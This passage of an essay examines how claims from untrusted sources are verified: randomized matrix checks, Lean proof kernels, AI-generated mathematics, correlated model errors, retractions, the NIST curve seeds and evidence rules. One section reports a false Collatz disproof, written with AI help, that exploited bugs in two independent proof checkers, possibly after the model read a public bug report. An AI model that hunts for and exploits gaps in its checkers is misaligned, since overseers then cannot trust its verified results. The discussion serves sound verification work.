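The chance of missing the error is at most one half, however large the matrices are. The University of Washington's *lecture 13* proves this using the difference $D = AB - C$. If the claim is false, $D$ has at least one nonzero entry. With the other coin tosses fixed, changing the toss for that entry's column from 0 to 1 changes one number in $Dr$ by the value of the entry. That number is therefore nonzero for at least one of the two outcomes, which exposes the error.

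Each new round of tosses halves the risk, so a wrong answer passes 20 rounds less than once in a million times. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million.

The test is much better at finding errors than looking at a few entries. Each round combines about half the columns, so an error anywhere is likely to affect the result. If one entry in a million is wrong, checking 20 at random has a 0.002% chance of finding it.

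Lecture slides from Georgetown University present the task as checking a claim from an untrusted prover. The prover must not know the coin tosses in advance, because it could then choose an error that the check would miss. If the prover doesn't know them, the bound on the chance of missing an error applies to every wrong answer, including one designed by a hostile source, which a track record can't guarantee.

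*Maverick* (2026) adapts the idea to language models that their owners run on somebody else's computer. It draws $r$ from a larger set of numbers, so with a billion possible values, a wrong product has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. It also notes that the basic test saves no time for multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, because checking the result takes as long as computing it. A patient who learned that a computer had run a model's calculations correctly would know only that "40 mg" really was the model's answer.

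### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians have a similar problem with proofs, because no researcher can personally check every result her own work depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

A proof in Lean has to spell out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows the rules of Lean's logic. Suppose a proof has established that every number divisible by 4 is even, and that 12 is divisible by 4. The kernel will accept the conclusion that 12 is even, because the second statement meets the condition in the first. It will reject the same step for 14, although 14 is even, because 14 isn't divisible by 4.

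People seldom write out all these inferences by hand, and instead use other programs, including language models, to search for them. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search". If a search program makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof. A proof that the kernel accepts is equally good evidence whether a great mathematician wrote it or a model produced it after 10,000 failures.

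### Trusting the checker

The kernel is also a program, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because it failed to check part of a definition. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that a colleague reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel with such a bug could be made to accept any claim. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

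The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it skip something else, and the proof exploited both gaps. Kumar thought this was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had read the public report of nanoda's bug. Two checkers protect much less against a source that searches for gaps in both than against ordinary mistakes, which are unlikely to fall into two unrelated gaps at once.

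The reference manual for Lean recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Someone trustworthy writes down the theorem, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem, that it uses no extra assumptions, and that several kernels accept it. The remaining risks include a flaw in Lean's logic, a bug that affects all the kernels, and a mistake in writing down the theorem.

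### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", but that formal statement would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

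People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If a formal statement accidentally included a condition that no numbers satisfy, it would be trivially true, and the kernel would rightly accept a proof of it.

Some statements are much harder to check than others. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the model Claude. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean long. But the statement is one line long and was already in Lean's standard library, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. By contrast, Buzzard describes a computer-checked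 proof of the classification of finite simple groups (the building blocks of symmetry) whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

People can also disagree about which statement they wanted proved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and accepted the result, though they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless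 it also establishes further properties. He is questioning whether the proof establishes the statement the prize asks for, rather than whether it is valid, and someone has to read both statements to settle that.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, beginning the largest test so far of checking claims without knowing how their source arrived at them. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena.

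OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the main argument of one, and that the other two relied on its construction. The company revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

This is weak evidence for Lean, because all three points come from a single error. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among them. The way the kernel works is a better reason for confidence in the checked results. If a proof needs a plus sign and has a minus sign, some inference will not follow, and the kernel will reject the proof.

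The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Those failures matter when a manuscript is unchecked, because a reader can't judge a selection of apparent successes without knowing how it was made. But a theorem with a valid Lean proof is equally certain however many other attempts failed.

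Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing that a result "is checked in Lean": whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it avoids exploiting a bug in Lean. He wrote in November that, for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four, though he had no reason to expect failures.

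About 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" might easily have assumed it did.

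Even when a translation states the same theorem, its proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked an OpenAI model to translate into Lean a bad proof of a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 when $x$ is 0. The model instead used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that the translation had passed could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

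Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that OpenAI published in September. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean code requires five and reaches its result by a different calculation. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So readers can accept the theorem, but they need to check the paper separately if they want to learn from its argument or reuse its intermediate steps.

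### Ramanujan's letters to Hardy

In 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a 25-year-old clerk in Madras who had largely taught himself mathematics, sent him letters containing about 120 results and almost no proofs. Ramanujan credited some of his discoveries to a family goddess, so asking how he knew them would have given Hardy little reassurance.

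Hardy sorted Ramanujan's results by checking them. He proved some himself, including a formula for an integral that was much harder to prove than he expected. Others were already known, such as one that went back to Laplace. Some were false, including several about prime numbers. Hardy could not verify a few of the formulas at all, but he decided that they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them.

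That last judgment was about the source rather than the claim, and it relied on Hardy's knowledge of what mathematicians can do. The same judgment would be riskier with a language model, which can learn what a deep formula looks like from thousands of real ones. Hardy also recognized that he sometimes needed the history. He replied to Ramanujan that, for some results that seemed new and important, nearly everything depended on how rigorous Ramanujan's proofs were.

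One of the false results shows why checking a few cases wouldn't have been enough. Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of $x^n$ in the series for $1/(1 - 2x + 2x^4 - 2x^9 + \cdots)$ is the whole number nearest to

$$\frac{1}{4n}\left(\cosh \pi\sqrt{n} - \frac{\sinh \pi\sqrt{n}}{\pi\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

For $n = 1$ this formula gives 1.98, and the coefficient is 2. For $n = 10$ it gives 231.94, and the coefficient is 232. Rounding gives the right whole number in the first ten cases, but the formula isn't true in general. Trying to understand why it came so close led Hardy and Ramanujan to their work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

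### Proofs that nobody can survey

Hardy could follow the proofs he found. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ, but a computer had to check well over a thousand cases, too many to check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by proof. Proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through one and see for herself that it worked. People who accept the four-color theorem rely partly on evidence that computers work properly, and Tymoczko considered the computer's check a kind of experiment. Their knowledge of the theorem would then be empirical, like knowledge of chemistry.

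Tymoczko compared the case to imaginary Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. After proving many results that they could follow, Simon began to announce others whose proofs were too long for them, and they came to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" has the same form. Unlike the Martians, people have good grounds for trusting computers, but those grounds come from engineering and physics.

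Burge replied in 1998 by extending his acceptance principle. He argued that a person who learns a theorem from a computer can know it a priori, meaning her justification doesn't rest on sense experience. She has to see the screen, but seeing it only gives her access to the claim, as hearing a colleague's words does. She may therefore believe it by default, without first gathering evidence about the machine.

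Burge's position has the advantage of treating long computer proofs and long human ones alike. A mathematician who checks a 200-page proof relies on her memory of page 1 when she reaches page 200, and people don't usually call her conclusion empirical for that reason. But known errors are a reason for doubt that overrides default trust, as they are with language models. Anyone who has heard about the false Collatz disproof needs evidence about the checker, such as which bugs its developers have fixed.

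In practice, surveyable proofs aren't always more certain. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka reports that twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure. Hales then led a project that finished checking the whole proof by computer in 2014. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero", though no human has read the proof. Whether this certainty counts as empirical makes little difference to someone who wants to use the theorem. But Tymoczko was right that such a proof no longer lets readers see why the theorem is true.

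### Claims with no short check

Most questions people ask aren't mathematical. If the retired pharmacist says she once telephoned a patient about a dangerous prescription, a listener can't confirm it by calculation. A forecast can be checked only after the time to act on it has passed. People who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about a judgment, such as whether a slightly longer QT interval is a risk worth taking. And some properties can't be detected by any available test.

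Claims that something doesn't exist are also hard to check. If a model's output includes a claim that two drugs interact dangerously, a pharmacist can look up that interaction. If the claim is that they don't, she has no specific interaction to look up and must repeat the search.

A patient can only partly check the citalopram figure himself. He can look up in a minute whether the current label gives 40 mg as the limit, without trusting the model. But he still can't test the limit itself, so he is trusting the FDA instead of the model.

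In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that listeners should ignore the source when they can inspect a claim directly, but that when they rely on testimony, who is speaking and what they lose by saying it are evidence. The two cases are easily confused. In one of Loi's experiments, the model GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of an argument about national security at 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and at 0.64 when the same text was attributed to the College Republicans. Judging only the reasoning should have produced the same score both times.

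A check can also require too many resources. Anthropic's published Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory while checking it. He could vouch for the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Suppose a claim has probability $p$ of being wrong, acting on it when it is wrong would cost $L$, and checking it costs $c$. A reliable check is then worthwhile when $pL > c$. With a 1% chance of error and a check that costs $5, the check is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $500.

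People therefore usually check a sample, whose size depends on the error rate they can accept. Sampling works well for a list of separate claims. If a hospital checks 300 of the 10,000 doses in a model's table and finds no mistakes, a mistake in one of the unchecked doses doesn't make the others wrong. Sampling works badly for a proof, because a single wrong sign can invalidate everything that follows, and a reader who checks only a few lines will probably miss it. The hospital should also choose its sample after the model has produced the table, so that the table can't be tailored to the sample. Freivalds' checker keeps her coin tosses secret for the same reason.

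### An instrument that confirms its own readings

When outside checks are expensive, it is natural to ask a source to check itself. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne who has never tested her fuel gauge, though it is in fact reliable. One day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full." She can see that it does.
2. The tank is full. She believes this because of the gauge.
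3. So the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, which means that the gauge was right this time.

She repeats this on many days, with different readings, and the gauge is right every time, so she concludes that it is reliable. This procedure plainly does not test the gauge. Philosophers call it bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself up by one's own bootstraps.

Vogel used the example to argue against reliabilism. Because the gauge is reliable, a reliabilist has to allow that, at step 2, Roxanne knows the tank is full. Seeing, simple logic and generalizing from many cases are reliable too, so a reliabilist has trouble saying where she goes wrong.

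Probability shows what is wrong with the method. Let $m$ be the result that the gauge matches Roxanne's belief about the tank. Since she takes that belief from the gauge,

$$P(m \mid \text{gauge accurate}) = P(m \mid \text{gauge broken}) = 1.$$

The result is certain whether or not the gauge works, so it shouldn't change her confidence in the gauge, however often she repeats the check. If she measured the fuel with a dipstick instead, a broken gauge would probably disagree with it sooner or later, so agreement would be evidence that the gauge works.

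Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. The obvious remedy is to require her to know this first, but then it is hard to see how she could ever begin. To test the gauge with a dipstick, she must trust her eyes, and to test her eyes, she must trust something else. I think this requirement is too strong, but Roxanne's case supports the weaker rule that a test counts in a source's favor only if the source could have failed it.

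By that standard, some self-checks are slightly useful. If a patient asks a model for the dose limit in five different ways and gets different figures, at least one is wrong. If he gets 40 mg each time, he has ruled out a model that makes up a new number for every question, but not one that learned the wrong number. For example, a model trained on the old label would give 60 mg all five times.

Lean's developers faced the problem when they set out to verify a kernel, the program that checks proofs in Lean. In October 2026 Lean began to ship with a new kernel called con-leche. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude, under close human supervision, wrote both the kernel and a proof that it accepts no contradictions. Con-leche's approval of that proof would mean little, since a faulty kernel might approve anything, so Lean's official kernel, which has a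 different design, checked it instead.

The proof also assumes that set theory, a standard foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be a reason not to trust the system.

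## What only a known history can supply

A good track record shows that a source is usually right, but not whether two good sources got an answer from the same earlier source, or which of their answers we should reject if that earlier source turns out to be unreliable.

### What agreement between sources is worth

A second report adds nothing if it only repeats the first, as with the two pharmacists who agreed on 40 mg. Suppose each of two sources is four times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. If the sources are independent, their agreement should raise a listener's even odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%, but if one copied the other, only to 4 to 1, or 80%. Each source could have the same track record in either case, so she can't learn which figure is right by checking the records separately.

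Comparing the sources' mistakes can help show whether they are independent. Shared correct answers are little evidence of a connection, because independent sources also agree whenever both are right. But independent sources have no particular reason to make the same odd mistake. Editors of ancient texts use this to work out which manuscripts are related. If two manuscripts contain the same strange error, one was probably copied from the other, or both were copied from a lost original.

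*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares mistakes in a similar way, across 349 models in one set of test results and 71 in another. Pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which was probably built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Both missed about 22% of all the questions, so they had plenty of chances to differ. As with the manuscripts, this agreement suggests a common origin but doesn't identify it.

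More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so someone who asks the two best models for separate opinions may get answers that are less independent than she expects. The models may agree partly because strong models miss mainly the hardest questions, and some of those have one especially tempting wrong answer. In other cases the answer key may be wrong.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure shared mistakes that allows for questions with tempting wrong answers. Each model answers a set of difficult science questions five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The measure is the number of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. If one model wrongly answers "B" three times,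 the other does so four times, and the rest of their answers are right, then 12 pairs are shared mistakes and 23 contain a mistake, which gives 52%. The paper compares the result for each two models with a prediction based on how often each is wrong and how often the wrong answers of all the other models coincide. If two models share more mistakes than predicted, difficult questions alone don't explain the excess.

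Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote don't fully explain this gap, because if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

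Agreement between two models can still be some evidence that their answer is right. Suppose that after one model answers, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If it is right, a second model would agree 90% of the time. If it is wrong, the second model would also be wrong 60% of the time, and 87% of those errors would be the same wrong answer, so it would agree about 52% of the time. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.52, or about 1.7, which raises the listener's confidence from 80% to 87%. Confidence would rise to 94% if the second answer were independent evidence as strong as the first.

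At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. A reliable way to check each proposed answer could identify the right one in all of those cases, which voting couldn't do. Someone who can check proofs benefits from asking many models, even if the models share most of their mistakes, because only one has to succeed. Shared mistakes matter most for claims that nobody can check quickly.

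Measured error rates also describe a whole set of questions, so they may not show that two models share a source for one answer. The models may be independent on most subjects but have learned a particular drug's dose from the same page. A listener can ask two pharmacists where they learned the dose, but few people could trace two models' answers to their training documents, which might reveal the shared page.

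### When a study is withdrawn

When a journal retracts a paper, for instance because someone invented the data, the paper no longer counts as evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. So people who believed the conclusion need to know how much of their confidence came from that paper.

Suppose a pharmacist starts with even odds that a drug works, and two independent trials each multiply those odds by four, leaving her 94% sure. If a journal retracts one of the trials, she can divide the odds by four and return to 80%. Now suppose another source is also 94% sure but can't say why. If the retracted trial played no part in its belief, 94% is still the right figure. If the trial was one of two equally strong reasons, the figure should be 80%, and if it was the only reason, 50%. A listener can't determine which case applies from the source's calibration over thousands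 of other claims.

A person who remembers the basis of a belief can recognize that a correction applies to that belief, but she may not give it up. Psychologists have found that people often go on using information after they have read and understood a correction.

Language models have been poor at recognizing retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered that an article was not retracted in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84%, and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88%. When the models did identify a retraction, they often gave wrong reasons. A test on the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles still in good standing produced only 28 false alarms.

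At these rates, a "yes" should change a reader's belief much more than a "no". Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a journal has retracted an article. If GPT OSS answers that the article is retracted, she should be more than 95% sure that it is. If it answers that the article isn't retracted, her estimate should fall only to about 8%. A "no" would be more reassuring from a system that looked up the article's current status, which is a form of live correction.

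A model that can recognize an article as retracted may still repeat the article's claims. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a small model, OLMo 3 7B, confidently presenting a scientific claim that later corrections had invalidated. The paper examines unlearning, altering a finished model so that it no longer produces something it learned.

Unlearning is the closest a developer can come to withdrawing a belief from a model's weights. It is hard to do accurately because a retracted finding usually also appears in review articles, news stories and later studies. Removing only the original article's effect could leave the claim in place, while removing everything related to it could destroy conclusions that other evidence still supports. A researcher who remembers why she believes each conclusion can review them one at a time.

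### The seeds of the NIST curves

Some faults don't show up when people test how something behaves. Websites use digital signatures to prove their identity, and one common method, called ECDSA, relies on elliptic curves. In one widely used family, each curve has the form

$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b,$$

where the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Everyone who uses a particular curve uses the same published value of $b$. If whoever chose $b$ knew of a secret weakness in that curve, the system would still seem to work perfectly. Genuine signatures would pass and ordinary forgeries would fail, but the person with the secret could forge signatures that passed too. Such a deliberate hidden weakness is called a backdoor.

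The US standards agency, NIST, adopted the curves in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as protecting them, had supplied a number called a seed for each curve without explaining where it came from. The value of $b$ depends on the seed through a hash function, which scrambles a number in a way nobody can practically reverse. This prevented the NSA from choosing a weak curve and then working out a seed for it. But Nemo, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, pointed out in 2013 that the agency could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Random-looking seeds could be the result of many attempts, so designers usually avoid suspicion by using numbers with an obvious origin, such as the square roots of 2 and 3.

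Many experts doubted that the NIST elliptic curves had a backdoor. Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023), cites the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who argued that weak curves would have to be fairly common for the NSA to find one by trial and error. They thought it implausible that the NSA knew of such a common weakness and nobody else had discovered it in 25 years.

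The best available history of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly generated them. He recalled hashing a sentence something like "Jerry deserves a raise," but he had lost the exact words when his computer was replaced or upgraded. He tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none worked. After Solinas died in 2023, Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the original inputs, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity.

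The phrase turned out to be a false lead. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced in October that an internal Claude model had found the real source. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) explains that the model looked for signs of random number generators common in the 1990s. In several seeds, the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48. Such generators apply a fixed formula to a starting number, so the same starting number always gives the same sequence. Claude reconstructed the generator's internal state from the seeds and ran the generator backward to find the starting numbers, which were clock readings from between May 1997 and April 1998.

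The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on August 16, 1997. Anyone can start the generator with that clock reading and get the same 160 bits. A coincidence is practically impossible, because the generator accepts only about 4 billion starting numbers, and even 2,000 candidates from each would cover about one in $10^{35}$ of all possible seeds. People therefore don't have to trust Claude or the NSA for the new history. According to ynet's *תעלומה בת 25 שנה נפתרה בחצי שעה*, Valsorda reproduced the process himself and confirmed that the seeds came from a generator started with the time.

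The discovery made a backdoor less likely. An honest programmer who needed random numbers in 1997 might well have used a standard generator and the clock. A dishonest one could have done the same, but would have had less reason to restrict the search this way.

The method also limits how many curves the NSA could have tried. Valsorda had estimated that roughly one candidate in 256 gives a usable curve of this size, so a run of 1,842 contains about seven. The agency could have tried many starting times and kept a convenient one, but only about 30 million seconds separate the earliest and latest dates, so runs of that length would have produced roughly 200 million usable curves. Such a search would have had a good chance of success only if the secret weakness affected at least about one usable curve in 200 million. Before the discovery, the only known limit on how many seeds the NSA might have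 tried was its computing power.

Some doubt remains. Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* reports that the original software rejected some valid curves and that nobody knows why, although Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible. These rejections may explain why the search for P-256 took 1,842 candidates, although Valsorda had estimated a 99% chance of finishing within 1,175. The seed for another curve, B-163, is still unexplained, as are the starting points that four of the curves use for their calculations.

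People can also alter a language model in ways that tests don't reveal, so a trustworthy record of who trained it, and how, can provide assurance that test scores can't.

### What courts accept in place of a history

Courts regularly have to decide whether a jury may hear a claim that nobody can fully account for. In US federal courts, Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows an ordinary witness to testify about something only if there is enough evidence for the jury to find that she has personal knowledge of it, usually because she saw or heard it. The rule thus requires a formation history, but the witness's own testimony can be enough to establish it, and the other side can question her about it.

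Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers in court to prove that it is true. Rule 802 generally excludes it. A pharmacist who saw a customer swallow six tablets may describe what she saw, but a neighbor who only heard the story from her usually may not repeat it as proof. Lawyers can't cross-examine the pharmacist by questioning the neighbor, and the pharmacist wasn't under oath when she told the story, so she didn't risk a perjury charge if she lied.

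Other rules allow some evidence without this kind of direct history, but require something else in its place.

| Rule | What is missing | What the court accepts instead |
|---|---|---|
| 803(5), recorded recollection | The witness's full memory of something she once knew | An accurate record that she made or adopted while the matter was fresh in her mind |
| 803(16), ancient documents | A chance to question the writer | Proof that the document is authentic and dates from before 1998 |
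| 702, expert testimony | Personal knowledge of the events in the case | Enough facts or data, and reliable methods reliably applied |
| Proposed 707, machine-generated evidence | A human expert who can be questioned about the output | The same standards of reliability that apply to an expert |

If the pharmacist wrote down the number of tablets that evening and later forgot it, a lawyer could read her note to the jury under Rule 803(5). The retired pharmacist has no such note to support her belief about the 40 mg limit, and she never observed the limit herself. She might be able to testify about it as an expert, and the court would then examine her methods and data.

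The exception for ancient documents could admit a dead merchant's ledger. A writer who made an entry decades before a lawsuit had no reason to slant it for that lawsuit, and better evidence has often disappeared. Because age doesn't make a writer accurate, the official notes to the rules still require the writer to have had firsthand knowledge, but a court can infer this from the circumstances. Daily stock counts, for example, suggest that whoever kept the ledger had seen the stock. Until 2017, any authentic document at least 20 years old qualified. The rule makers replaced the age requirement with a fixed cutoff date because computers now preserve enormous amounts of old text, much of it unreliable.

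The hearsay rule applies to statements by people, so it generally doesn't cover a computer's output. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that a party offering an AI-generated estimate of damages usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. More worryingly, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The officer has personal knowledge of what appeared on the screen, but this gives the jury no reason to think the conclusion is right.

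Proposed Rule 707 would address this gap when no expert testifies about the output. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, it would apply Rule 702's standards to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The draft exempts simple instruments such as thermometers. It would allow evidence of reliability in place of a full account of how the machine reached its answer. But the requirement of sufficient facts or data could make part of the machine's history relevant, and *Ai Forensic Tools* predicts that lawyers will argue about training data as well as error rates. Companies that want to keep their methods secret may be unwilling to provide this information.

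The rule is not in force. The committee that drafted it voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment. The Justice Department dissented, arguing that existing rules already cover relevant evidence, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. A trial lawyers' association objected that the rule could make it harder to use routine evidence such as surveillance footage. Other critics thought the cost of technical experts would disadvantage poorer litigants. The law professor Andrea Roth suggested narrowing the rule to "computer-generated conclusions."

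In June 2026 the senior rules committee sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin proposes using hearsay law instead. If courts treated a model's conclusion like a person's out-of-court statement, they would normally exclude the officer's testimony unless an exception applied.
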